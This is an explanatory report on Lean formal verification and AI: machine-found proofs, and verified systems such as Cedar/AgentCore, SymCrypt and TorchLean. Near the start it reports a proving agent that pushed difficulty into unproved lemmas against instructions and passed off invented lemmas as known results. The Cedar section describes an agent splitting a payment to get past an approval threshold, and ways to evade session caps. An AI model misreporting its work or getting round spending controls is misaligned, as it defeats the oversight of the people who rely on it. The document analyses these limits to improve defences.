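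Lean itself was essential to all four versions. A language model that is right 99% of the time at each step has less than a 1% chance of getting 500 steps in a row right. If Lean checks each step, the model can retry the faulty ones, and the length of the argument matters much less. When Tsoukalas and colleagues examined a sample of failed attempts, they found that the agent often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one unproved lemma that merely reworded the original problem, even when instructed not to. In several other attempts, the agent invented lemmas and left them unproved, describing them as known results from the literature. A tired referee might have missed either problem in an ordinary written proof, but in Lean each unproved lemma was marked with a visible `sorry`.

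### Theorems that AI has found

One of the nine Erdős problems, number 125, is about sums of numbers from two collections. The first collection contains the numbers that use only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3, which begin 0, 1, 3, 4, 9. The second contains the numbers that use only those digits in base 4, which begin 0, 1, 4, 5, 16. The question, open since 1996, was whether the sums of one number from each collection always make up at least some fixed share above zero of the whole numbers, however far one counts. Nexus proved that they don't, because the share repeatedly drops as close to zero as one likes.

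Nexus had earlier proved a different statement under the same name. That formal statement used ordinary density, which requires the share to settle to a single value. Lean accepted the proof, but when the team read the result, they saw that the question had to mean "lower density". Nexus then solved the corrected problem.

The team also had Gemini translate 492 open questions from an online encyclopedia of number sequences into formal statements. Before attempting a question, the agent had to prove that the formal definition gave the right first few terms of the sequence. Nexus found 44 proofs that also passed a manual check that the translation was correct and the result was new.

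Simple counts of AI discoveries from this period can mislead. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro proved several Erdős problems and Aristotle formalized the proofs. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes these problems as low-hanging fruit, and one of them had already appeared in a 2012 test to select China's Olympiad team. Another project, discussed in *From Solvers to Research* (2026), screened 700 problems listed as open and reported 13 successes. The paper warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because the AI had found some of the solutions in existing papers.

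The results of autumn 2026 went much further. OpenAI's October release contained 377 results, almost all from a simple prompt, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. They included two proofs of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a stronger statement that includes the original. He and Claude had made many rounds of attempts, and his expertise played a major role until, by his account, Claude left him behind.

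Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note. Claude's attempts at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge chose not to release them. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Two separate tools had confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and several kernels had accepted it.

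Without Lean, Alpöge's proof would have been close to worthless, because nobody can read it. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that on the same day the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page human-written draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, in ordinary mathematical prose. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it. Human readers could at least argue about Masullo's draft, whereas Alpöge's proof gives them certainty but so far little understanding.

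### Does training on proofs improve other reasoning?

Better theorem proving is a narrow gain in capability. Funding Lean would speed up AI much more broadly if models trained on formal proofs also became better at programming, science or planning.

In the announcement of Amazon's gift, quoted by Computer Weekly, Amazon's Cook and Bice credit Lean with a pivotal role in the development of AI reasoning. They call the generation of formal proofs "a key method for training models with lower error rates", and add that models now solve research-level problems correctly. AlphaProof's record supports the claim about error rates if it refers to errors in mathematics. Cook and Bice offer no experiment to support a broader claim, and they were explaining why their company had just made a large gift to Lean.

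The 2025 Olympiad is the best evidence that strong mathematical reasoning does not depend on Lean. An experimental general-purpose model from OpenAI solved five of the six problems in ordinary language under the contest's time limits, though its proofs were graded by former medallists rather than by the Olympiad. Gemini Deep Think got the same score with official certification. A year earlier, DeepMind scored seven points fewer, with problems translated by hand into formal language and up to three days to solve them. DeepMind also tried a natural-language system on the 2024 problems and called the results promising.

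Developers have since found substitutes for checking proofs in Lean. *MaxProof* describes how MiniMax, a Chinese company, trained a verifier, a model that judges written proofs, and used it to improve its M3 model. M3 then passed the human gold-medal threshold on the problems of the 2025 Olympiad and the 2026 US olympiad. Such a verifier can be wrong, and a model in training may learn to exploit its errors, but it can judge arguments that nobody has formalized. General-purpose AI has also produced major mathematics without Lean. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a prominent open problem that a general-purpose system solved on its own, after which mathematicians including Noga Alon and Tim Gowers checked and simplified the proof.

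These examples show that a model can reason well without using Lean, but they don't rule out that Lean was part of its training. AI companies publish little about how they train their best models, and a model that answers in English may have practised on millions of formal proofs. Similarly, the Nexus experiment shows that a general model needs no specialist prover for those nine problems, but not how Gemini became good enough to solve them without one.

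Progress in general AI has clearly produced better theorem provers, but the evidence that theorem proving has produced better general AI is mostly circumstantial. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes Kimina-Prover, which alternates between ordinary-language reasoning and pieces of Lean code, and a DeepSeek system that uses informal reasoning to strengthen formal proving. Aarhus University, where one of the Nexus researchers works, says that the strongest systems, both formal and informal, are now usually built around general-purpose models such as GPT Pro and Gemini Pro.

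A direct test would give two copies of one model equal amounts of further training, one on Lean proofs and the other on problems with checkable answers or programs with tests. Researchers would then compare the copies on tasks that involve neither, such as finding the flaw in a medical argument. Without the second copy, an improvement might only show that more training helps.

Training a model to prove theorems in Lean should improve its reasoning elsewhere somewhat, because it rewards covering every case and breaking large problems into parts. But Lean can reward only what someone can state formally, so it gives no practice in interpreting vague requests or weighing conflicting evidence, which make up much of what people ask AI systems to do. Lean has probably been one useful training signal among several, and general models would probably reason nearly as well today without it. It contributes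 much more when a task is too long for anyone to check, as with Alpöge's proof.

### Stronger mathematics and weaker encryption

Better mathematical AI could weaken the encryption that protects online communication. Much of this encryption relies on calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. In a simplified version, someone picks a secret number, raises 3 to that power, divides the result by 17 and publishes the remainder. If the remainder is 13, an eavesdropper can try 1, 2, 3 and 4 and find that the secret is 4. Real systems use secrets of nearly 80 digits, so trying every possibility is infeasible.

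Many of these systems replace ordinary multiplication with an operation on the points of an elliptic curve, a curve with an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Quanta Magazine cites secure web browsing and bitcoin as applications of these curves. These systems are secure only as long as nobody knows a shortcut from the published result back to the secret. Mathematicians have looked for a shortcut for decades without success, but they have not proved that none exists. Their failure to find one is weaker evidence once AI systems can find arguments that generations of experts missed.

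The famous results of autumn 2026 are not such shortcuts. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis gives an attacker little help, because anyone with a method that relied on the hypothesis could already have run it and seen whether it worked. Quanta Magazine also reports on an AI-assisted race to find elliptic curves of high rank, where rank measures how many solutions a curve has in fractions. Encryption uses a different version of these curves, in which numbers wrap around like the remainders in the toy example, so a record rank does not expose anyone's messages. The worry is that the skills behind these results could also be used to find a shortcut.

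Lean would contribute little to an attack on encryption, because someone who thinks they have found a shortcut can test it on a key whose secret they already know. Funding Lean therefore adds less to this danger than training stronger general models does. Lean also offers a limited defence. Engineers can use it to prove that a program carries out an encryption method exactly as its designers described, but the proof doesn't protect against someone breaking the method itself.

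Replacing a broken method would take years, and the replacement would protect only new messages. An eavesdropper who had recorded old traffic could still read it. Many organizations are already moving to methods designed to resist quantum computers, which could undo the elliptic-curve calculation. Those methods depend on different mathematical problems, which nobody has proved to be hard either.

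## Which safety guarantees have been proved with Lean so far?

Most guarantees proved with Lean concern ordinary software, such as compression and encryption programs. Cedar, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), instead limits what AI agents may do. Only TorchLean concerns the behaviour of AI models themselves, and its guarantees cover narrow numerical properties of neural networks, which fall far short of showing that a chatbot or an agent is safe.

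| System | What it does | In use? | What the guarantee concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| lean-zip | Compresses files | Demonstration | Ordinary software |
| SampCert | Adds noise to statistics to protect privacy | Yes, in an AWS service | Ordinary software |
| SymCrypt | Encrypts data | Verified parts are in test versions of Windows | Ordinary software |
| Signal Shot | Aims to verify the Signal messaging app | No finished proof by September 2026 | Ordinary software |
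| Cedar and AgentCore Policy | Decide which actions an AI agent may take | Yes | Software that confines an AI |
| TorchLean | Runs and checks neural networks in Lean | Research framework | The AI's own behaviour |

These guarantees all rely on Lean's checking, which has had bugs. The faults people have found in the systems themselves came instead from code outside the proofs or from rules that did not match what their writers intended.

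### An AI-written compression library

lean-zip is the Lean version of the zlib compression library that Claude wrote and verified. Its main theorem is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. Attackers don't have to start by compressing a file, however. They can send the decompressor any bytes they like, and this theorem covers only bytes that lean-zip's own compressor produced.

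kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on lean-zip in April 2026. The blogger gave the code to a Claude agent after removing the theorems and documentation, so that Claude would not give up on learning that the code was verified. Claude ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed software enormous numbers of malformed inputs, for about 19 hours. After 105 million attempts it had found no memory errors in the Lean code, but it had found two bugs outside the proofs.

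One bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting C++ code that every compiled Lean program needs. To store an array of n bytes, the runtime set aside 24 + n bytes, calculated with 64-bit numbers, which go back to 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1. Claude made a 156-byte ZIP file whose compressed data was falsely listed as 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes long. The sum came to 23, so the program set aside 23 bytes and then tried to read a vast amount of data into them. Attackers can sometimes use an overflow like this to take control of a program, and this one affected every version of Lean 4 at the time.

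The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP headers, about which nobody had proved any theorems. This code used the size given in the header without checking it, so a tiny file could make the program try to allocate several exabytes of memory and crash. The ordinary `unzip` program checks the header against the actual file first.

The original C library has a worse record. The change list in zlib's *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library* includes several memory errors in versions up to 1.3.2, one of which could write up to 8 megabytes past the end of a 32-kilobyte buffer. Verification seems to have worked very well in the code it covered. But the C library is the one in everyday use, and anyone replacing it with lean-zip would first have to deal with lean-zip's unverified parts.

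### Privacy in published statistics

Differential privacy is a way to publish statistics without revealing whether any particular person is in the data. A program adds random noise to each statistic. Suppose you are one of 100 people in a medical database who have a certain mutation. Without you, the count would be 99. The program should be almost equally likely to publish any given number whether or not you are in the database.

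Formally, a program M is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases t and t′ that differ by one person, and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(t) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(t′) ∈ S].

If ε is 0.1, one person's presence changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.11. One way to achieve this for a count is to add discrete Laplace noise, a random whole number k whose probability is proportional to e^(−ε|k|). To publish 103, the program must add 3 if the true count is 100 and 4 if it is 99. Adding 3 is e^0.1 times as likely as adding 4. Because the two counts differ by one, the ratio is never larger than that for any published number.

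Some programs generated the noise using the rounded numbers with which computers usually represent fractions, and the rounding let attackers recover private information. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (de Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues, 2024) presents SampCert, a Lean library that avoids rounding by using exact whole-number methods. The library contains proofs that its programs draw Laplace and Gaussian noise with exactly the right probabilities, and that adding this noise gives the promised privacy.

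The proofs total more than 12,000 lines. The proof for Gaussian noise relies on Fourier analysis, which mathematicians had already added to Mathlib, and the researchers knew of no simple proof without it. This is an example of pure mathematics in Mathlib making a software guarantee easier to prove.

AWS uses SampCert in Clean Rooms, a service that lets companies analyse their combined data without showing each other their records. SampCert's guarantee assumes that the computer supplies truly random bits and that the translation from Lean into the code AWS runs is correct. De Medeiros and colleagues kept that translation simple by building their programs from only four basic operations.

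The customer can still choose an ε so large that the theorem, though true, guarantees almost no privacy. If ε is 10, one person's presence may change the probability of a result by a factor of about 22,000. Privacy also weakens with repeated questions. Ten answers with an ε of 0.1 each have a combined ε of 1, which allows a factor of about 2.7. SampCert includes a proved rule for adding up these privacy losses, so a service that keeps a correct running total can cap them.

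Cook and Bice also report Lean correctness proofs for AWS Neuron, which translates programs for Amazon's AI chips, and for the protocol that repairs damaged storage in Amazon's Aurora database. According to Computer Weekly, one scientist working with a language model proved the Aurora result in much less time than it would have taken by hand. Cook and Bice do not state the theorems, so it is hard to judge what the proofs guarantee.

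### Encryption in Windows and Signal

SymCrypt is Microsoft's encryption library, used in Windows and Azure. Microsoft announced in June 2025 that it would rewrite parts of it in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors, and verify the new code in Lean. The first complete proofs came a year later. They cover SHA-3, which computes short fingerprints of data, and ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key and is designed to resist quantum computers. The verified code is in the Insider builds of Windows, the versions that volunteers test before general release.

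Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* explains the method. AI agents help translate the public standard into Lean, keeping the same loops and steps so that a cryptographer can compare the two line by line. Engineers run the Lean version on the standard's official test cases. The tool Aeneas then translates the Rust code into Lean, and engineers and AI agents prove that, for every valid input, the translated code gives the same result as the standard.

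One step of ML-KEM, for example, transforms a list of 256 numbers so that later multiplications are faster. The standard describes this step with three nested loops, while the Rust code has different versions for different processors. The theorem is that every version gives the same result as the standard's loops.

SymCrypt's specification is based on an official document that experts have studied for years. Most safety specifications have no such reference, which is their worst problem. The proof is also unusually close to the running program, because Microsoft verifies the code its engineers wrote instead of a separate model. People must still trust Aeneas, the Rust compiler, and small hand-written Lean descriptions of some processor instructions. The theorem covers only the program's results, so an attacker might still learn a secret from how long a calculation takes.

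A correct implementation does not keep data secure if the encryption method itself is weak. *CatCrypt* (Spitters, 2026) addresses this problem with Lean proofs about the security of 172 protocols and components, 110 of which are connected to Rust reference code. Such proofs generally show only that breaking a method is at least as hard as solving some mathematical problem.

Signal Shot is a more ambitious project to verify both the Signal messaging protocol and the Rust code that implements it. Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the Lean FRO announced it in April 2026 at a workshop in Paris. The foundation's president, Max Tegmark, is well known for his work on AI risk, so this is one of the few Lean projects with a direct link to the AI safety community.

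Slides from the Beneficial AI Foundation (2026) describe the first stage as writing precise models of the protocol and of an attacker, then proving security properties. Within the protocol, PQXDH sets up the first shared key between two people, the Double Ratchet keeps changing the key as they exchange messages, and SPQR adds protection against quantum computers. A finished theorem would cover only attackers who fit the model. If the modeled attacker can read and alter all network traffic but can't break into a phone, the guarantee would not apply to someone whose phone has spyware on it.

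Signal Shot has good partners but few visible results. In *Software Verification in Lean*, Bhargavan (2026) promised that his company, Cryspen, would contribute along with the Aeneas team. Cryspen had already proved properties of the core of Signal's SPQR code, such as that it will not crash unexpectedly, and those proofs run again whenever Signal's engineers change the code. But Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* described verification of the full codebase as "still some distance away". The Lean FRO's history, which runs to September 2026, includes the announcement but no finished proof from the project, though five months is not long for a project of this size.

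### Rules for AI agents

Cedar is a language for writing rules about who may do what. Each rule permits or forbids some action, and a program called the authorizer applies the rules to each request. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* reports about 1.17 million downloads.

AWS spent about six months building a model of Cedar in Lean and proving theorems about it, according to AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development*. Slides by de Moura list three of the theorems. Cedar denies a request if any forbid rule applies to it, even if a permit rule also applies. Cedar allows a request only if at least one permit rule applies to it. Any rule that Cedar's validator accepts always evaluates to true or false.

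The theorems are about the Lean model, but customers use a Rust program about ten times as large. Every night, AWS runs about 100 million random requests through both and checks that their answers match. It doesn't release a new version of Cedar until the model, proofs and tests are up to date. This is excellent engineering, but it doesn't prove that the two always agree. If they disagreed on one random request in a trillion, the tests would take about 27 years on average to find a disagreement.

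Since 3 March 2026, AWS has offered Cedar to all customers as a way to control AI agents (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a tool that sends payments. In AgentCore, a gateway checks each tool request against the customer's Cedar rules before the tool runs, and denies any request the rules don't permit.

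AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* recommends treating the language model as an untrusted actor, because it may make things up or obey malicious instructions hidden in a web page or email. The rules are outside the model, so no argument or hidden instruction can change them. The gateway also omits from the agent's tool list any tool that the rules never permit it to use.

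Customers can describe a rule in English and have a language model write it in Cedar. A tool called Cedar Analysis then looks for logical mistakes. It would catch a rule that requires a customer to be in both the Gold and Platinum tiers, since no request could satisfy it, or one that permits discounts on orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100, since that covers every order. It can also compare two versions of a rule and report whether the new one permits more. However, it can't check whether a rule matches what the customer wanted, so a sensible-looking rule with the wrong limit will pass.

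Cedar's decisions also depend on what the agent puts in its request. One of AWS's sample rules allows bulk discounts for Platinum customers, except on limited-edition products. The customer's tier comes from a login token that the model can't alter, but the list of product types comes from the model. If the agent leaves "limited edition" off the list, the rule permits the discount. To prevent this, the tool that applies the discount would have to check the products itself.

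### The split payment

AWS offers a sample rule that lets an agent transfer funds when the amount is less than $10,000. Without the part that checks the user's permissions, it looks like this:

```
permit(principal, action == Action::"transfer_funds", resource)
when { context.input.amount < 10000 };
```

Suppose an agent has to pay a $25,000 invoice. It requests a transfer of the whole amount, and the gateway denies the request because no permit rule applies, as the theorem about explicit permission requires. The agent then requests transfers of $9,000, $9,000 and $7,000. The gateway allows all three because each is below $10,000, and the supplier receives the full $25,000.

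The person who wrote the rule probably wanted someone to approve large payments, but the rule limits only the size of each transfer. An agent might split a large invoice into smaller transfers even if it isn't malicious, since that is an obvious way to finish the job. Cedar would still have worked correctly at every step, and every theorem about it would still be true.

The customer can't fix this by writing a better Cedar rule. Cedar gives the same answer to the same request whatever happened before, so it cannot add up earlier payments. This was deliberate, because rules without memory are much easier to analyse. AWS acknowledges the problem in *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*, which gives the example of an agent that places a series of orders, each under the approval threshold.

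To address this, AWS released Dogwood in August 2026, a language that extends Cedar with rules that can refer to what the agent has already done in the current session. A Dogwood rule could forbid any transfer that brings the session's total to $10,000 or more. The agent's first $9,000 payment would go through, but the second would bring the total to $18,000, so the gateway would deny it. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* gives a similar example with a limit of 3,000 and a series of transfers of 1,000 each, in which the gateway allows two and denies the third.

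This solves the simplest form of the problem, but whoever writes a Dogwood rule has to think about timing. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an agent that sends three $2,000 transfers at once under a $5,000 cap. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is still zero when all three requests arrive, so the gateway allows $6,000. Changing one word makes the rule add up requested transfers instead, and the gateway then denies the third.

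The agent may also be able to reset the total by starting a new session, because the total covers only one session and the program that calls the gateway chooses the session's identifier. AWS warns that a similar limit, on the number of calls, is "not a security control against a determined caller" for the same reason. Whether an agent can start a new session depends on how the developer built the application around it. AWS's *Temporal policies* also sets a maximum window of 24 hours, so an agent that waits a day between payments can exceed any limit on the total. The gateway can't count payments the agent makes outside it, such as through a bank's website.

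According to InfoQ, Cedar's analysis tools don't work on the history-dependent rules that Dogwood allows, so a customer who adds a running total loses some of Cedar's mathematical checking. The rule that best matches what the customer wants is therefore harder to check than the simple rule that the agent evaded.

### Cook's claim of certainty

Byron Cook of Amazon told Computer Weekly that "mathematical proof gives certainty that a system cannot misbehave". In the split-payment case, Cedar, the system that the Lean theorems describe, does not misbehave, but the agent does, at least as the company would see it. Cook's claim is true only if "system" means the authorizer and "misbehave" means making a decision that contradicts the rules. Most people who hear it will think of the agent and the harm it might do.

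Even the narrow version of the guarantee is certain only for the Lean model of the authorizer. The evidence for the Rust program is very strong, but it comes from testing. The guarantee also covers only requests that reach the gateway. The largest problem is that the rules may not do what people want, and AWS's own examples show how easily this happens.

AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives a requirement that refunds be $500 or less, then a Cedar rule that permits only amounts below $500, so the gateway would refuse a refund of exactly $500. This mistake is harmless because the rule is stricter than the requirement.

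Two others are more serious. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* is a tutorial about a fictional private bank whose agent trades shares for clients. Total trades in a session must not exceed $60,000, but the published rule adds up a cost attached to requests for market prices, not to trades. If an agent requested one price and then made ten trades, the rule would count only the request.

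The bank's other requirement is that the agent lose the power to trade after 15 minutes without contact from the human adviser. The published rule does the reverse, permitting trades unless the adviser has been in contact during the last 15 minutes. A gateway that applied it perfectly would let the agent trade only when nobody had been supervising it. Cedar Analysis doesn't catch this mistake because it looks for logic that is impossible or always true, and it doesn't cover rules of this type anyway.

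Amazon's own staff made this mistake in a tutorial meant to teach customers how to write such rules, so a company with less experience and hundreds of rules will make mistakes too. No money was at risk in the tutorial, and a bank that tested the rule with a few examples would probably notice the problem.

AgentCore is the most useful safety application of Lean so far. It limits what an agent can do without anyone having to understand the model inside, even when an attacker has taken over the model's instructions. It works best for outright bans, such as never letting an agent use the tool for deleting records. Limits on amounts are weaker because an agent can split an amount across several actions, and rules that depend on the agent's reports being true are weaker still.

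### Neural networks in Lean

TorchLean is the only one of these systems in which theorems can describe what an AI model does. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a Lean version of PyTorch, the standard software for building neural networks. Verification tools usually check a converted copy of a network, and the conversion can change what the network computes. TorchLean uses the same definition of the network to run it, train it and prove things about it.

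Neural networks learn through backpropagation, a procedure that calculates how a small change in each of the network's numbers would affect its error. In one of their main theorems, George and colleagues proved that their version of backpropagation calculates these effects correctly for every network built from the parts it supports. This rules out some programming mistakes, but a correctly trained network can still learn to do something harmful.

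TorchLean can also check limits on a network's output. For example, an artificial neuron might compute 2a − b and replace any negative result with 0. If a is between 0.9 and 1.1 and b is between 0.4 and 0.6, then 2a is between 1.8 and 2.2, so the output is between 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2 and 2.2 − 0.4 = 1.8. These limits hold for all of the infinitely many inputs in those ranges. Repeating the calculation through every layer gives limits on the output of the whole network.

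These limits are often too loose. If x is between 0 and 1, the same method puts x − x between −1 and 1 because it treats the two copies of x as unrelated, but the answer is always 0. The limits tend to get looser over many layers until they are useless. More careful methods track how quantities depend on one another. TorchLean lets outside programs do that work and produce a certificate, a record of the calculation that Lean can check, so the programs themselves don't have to be trusted.

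A typical guarantee is that an image classifier gives the same answer when every pixel changes by a tiny amount. This helps if someone might tamper with the image, but the original answer may be wrong, and the theorem doesn't cover larger changes. George and colleagues tested TorchLean on examples like this one, on simple control systems, and on networks that model physical equations.

A proof about a network also has to apply to the network as people run it. Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, and researchers have used rounding errors to successfully attack networks that earlier tools had certified as robust. TorchLean therefore includes definitions of rounded arithmetic, but its code for the graphics processors that run large networks is unverified. George and colleagues state this limitation openly, which makes it easier to see what a given theorem assumes.

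TorchLean includes a definition of attention, the central component of the language models behind chatbots, but a correct definition doesn't prove anything about what a chatbot will write. There is also no safety theorem about the model inside an AgentCore agent. AWS can prove that Cedar applies the payment rule, but not that the agent won't split the payment.

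## Which AI safety problems can proofs reach, and which can they not?

Proofs are easiest to apply to the software and hardware that AI runs on, because engineers designed both and can describe them exactly. They are hardest to apply to the effects of an AI's actions on people and the physical world. Proving theorems about how to build well-behaved AI, or limits on what a neural network can output, is of intermediate difficulty.

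*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that a proof about any of these problems depends on a property, a model, some assumptions and a match between the formal version and the deployed system.

### The software and hardware on which AI runs

A chatbot's neural network runs inside a lot of ordinary software. A server groups requests from many customers into batches and sends them to graphics processors. Even if the neural network worked perfectly, a fault in the server could show one customer's data to another or let an attacker shut the service down.

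*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project that aims to build such a server with machine-checked proofs. Its funder is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the British agency for which Dalrymple wrote his case for mathematical safety. In its 2026 call for proposals, ARIA asks teams to do most of this work with AI, arguing that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI".

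Keeping customers apart is a good example of a requirement that someone can write down. Let `reply a others` be the server's answer to request `a` while it is also handling the requests in `others`. A first draft might be:

```
∀ a others others', reply a others = reply a others'
```

This means your answer is the same whatever other customers send, so it can't contain any of their data. The draft covers every route by which data might leak, including routes nobody has thought of. *Subversion resistance for free from formal verification* presents this coverage as the main advantage of using proof to defend against very capable AI, whose plans people could not foresee.

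A real server would fail the draft, though, because graphics processors round their arithmetic. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1004 rounds to 1000, and adding the other 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1008, which rounds to 1010. A server may group its sums differently when it is busy, and a tiny difference in a sum occasionally changes a word in the reply.

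Engineers could require the answers to match only when the other requests are the same in number and length. A customer might then learn how busy the server is, which seems harmless. Engineers would also have to decide how to treat timing. Some servers reuse work on text they have already processed, so an unusually fast reply can reveal that somebody else recently sent the same text. Once they have made these choices, engineers can write the requirement in a few lines.

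AI has made the proofs themselves much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with the start-up Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs cover the code the processor runs, so nobody has to trust the compiler. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) reports that Claude wrote a billion lines for the project, more than twenty times as many as Axiom's agents wrote to classify the finite simple groups. The proofs are in Rocq, so much of the progress on this target does not depend on Lean or its donors.

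Anthropic introduces the project by calling for ways to prove that code is "free of bugs", which goes further than proving that it has certain security properties. Keles is optimistic about formal verification but warns that people mean many different things when they call a system verified.

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) reports an even cheaper project, in which one person used consumer AI subscriptions to produce a system in five weeks, from the application down to a chip design ready for manufacture, with some verification at every layer. He concludes that checking proofs by machine now saves more time than it takes, because it makes large amounts of AI-written code usable. But he is a specialist in formal methods who had wanted to do this for many years, and he doesn't claim that others could repeat it.

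Verification of AI chips is at an earlier stage. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) includes a case study of NVDLA, an open-source chip design for running neural networks. The study deliberately covers only one module, which receives requests to change the chip's settings. The natural property to verify is that the module never lets an unauthorized request through. The paper lists several things the field still lacks, such as reliable reference answers for judging AI-written checks. Another gap is the code that runs on graphics processors, which TorchLean leaves unverified. Fonseca notes in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that the start-up SF-Tensor is formalizing PTX, Nvidia's low-level language for such code, in Lean.

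Physical access is a harder problem, since a theorem about a program doesn't stop someone from tampering with the machine. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) combines proofs with physical barriers in a design meant to protect trained models from the most capable foreign governments. The design splits the building's systems into separate compartments. Formally verified rules govern how the compartments exchange data, and some devices let data flow in only one direction. RAND believes such centres can be built now with established technology. They would have little connection to the outside world, fixed software and few people allowed in. These restrictions allow strong guarantees but make the centres unsuitable for most uses of AI, so RAND recommends them mainly for national security and emergency response.

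All this protects the model from thieves and customers from one another. It could also improve safety by stopping a model from copying itself to another computer. But even a perfectly verified server will deliver harmful output if the model writes it.

### How experts rank formal verification

Security specialists think this work is important. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks what would do most for AI security, based partly on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. Formal verification of security properties, such as the prevention of unauthorized copying, came ninth in importance. Permission systems for AI agents, of the kind Amazon's Cedar provides, came third. One author co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing agents and could gain from both recommendations. RAND disclosed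 this and told its independent reviewers before they began.

Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) describes a separate RAND report, published by June 2026, on whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure AI runs on.

Experts across AI safety have been less enthusiastic about the broader idea of verifying AI. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 technical research areas, and 53 rated the areas they knew. They scored importance from 1 to 5 by how strongly they agreed that solving the problem would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. They scored tractability by how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. The survey ranked areas by the product of the two average scores, leaving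 out 29 that had too few ratings.

| Research area | Rank out of 76 | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4 | 4.67 | 4.22 |
| Confidential computing and isolation | 23 | 4.57 | 3.43 |
| Debate | 32 | 4.10 | 3.50 |
| Building verifiable and robust AI architectures | 45 | 3.92 | 3.33 |
| Formal verification of AI systems | 54 | 3.82 | 3.09 |
| Embedded agency | 59 | 3.55 | 3.09 |
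| Robustness to small changes in input | 65 | 3.25 | 3.00 |

Eleven people rated formal verification. Their average answer was close to "agree" on whether it was important and almost neutral on whether $10 million, the amount Gerko gave to Lean and Mathlib a few months later, would help. The respondents disagreed most about verifiable architectures, which twelve people rated. The variance of their scores averaged 2.80, and an even split between the lowest and highest possible scores would give about 4, so some thought the area very promising and others thought it nearly hopeless.

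The samples are small, and O'Brien and colleagues tell readers to treat the results as a rough guide. The tractability score is out of date, at least for software, because the survey closed in March 2025, when proving things about 123 libraries would have taken specialists years. The importance score is probably less out of date, since it depends more on what proofs can cover than on how much work they take. The label "formal verification of AI systems" also covers both the server and the neural network it runs, and the difference between them may explain much of the disagreement.

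### Theorems about alignment

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Some of their work is mathematical, and its theorems are about general ways to build or supervise an AI rather than a particular model.

The quantilizer, an idea from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI safety organization, is a simple example. An AI that looks for the highest-scoring action may choose something extreme, because the score left out a kind of harm nobody expected. A quantilizer starts from the actions an ordinary employee might take, each with its usual probability. It ranks them by score and picks at random from, say, the best tenth. Every action is then at most ten times as likely as it would be from the employee. If the employee would cause a disaster one time in a million, the quantilizer would do so at most one time in 100,000.

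Nobody has to know in advance what the disaster is. Let `γ a` be the probability that the employee takes action `a`, `Q a` the probability that the quantilizer does, `q` the fraction it chooses from, and `c a` the harm done. Once someone has defined these, the theorem is:

```
theorem quantilizer_bound (hc : ∀ a, 0 ≤ c a) :
    ∑ a, Q a * c a ≤ (1 / q) * ∑ a, γ a * c a
```

The left side is the average harm from the quantilizer, and the right side is the employee's average harm divided by `q`. The proof takes only a few lines, because `Q a` is never more than `γ a / q`, and a current AI theorem prover would find it immediately.

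Using the theorem is much harder than proving it. Somebody has to supply realistic probabilities for what the employee would do, and engineers have to show that a trained neural network chooses its actions this way. Repetition also weakens the guarantee. If a quantilizer makes ten choices, and a particular disaster requires all ten to go a certain way, that disaster can be up to ten billion times as likely as it would be with the employee.

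Even so, AI provers could revive this kind of work by helping researchers find good definitions as well as prove theorems about them. Few people do this work, and those who spent months on a proof had little time to try other ideas. With a good prover, a researcher could ask for the obvious consequences of a new definition, learn within hours that it contradicts itself, and move on.

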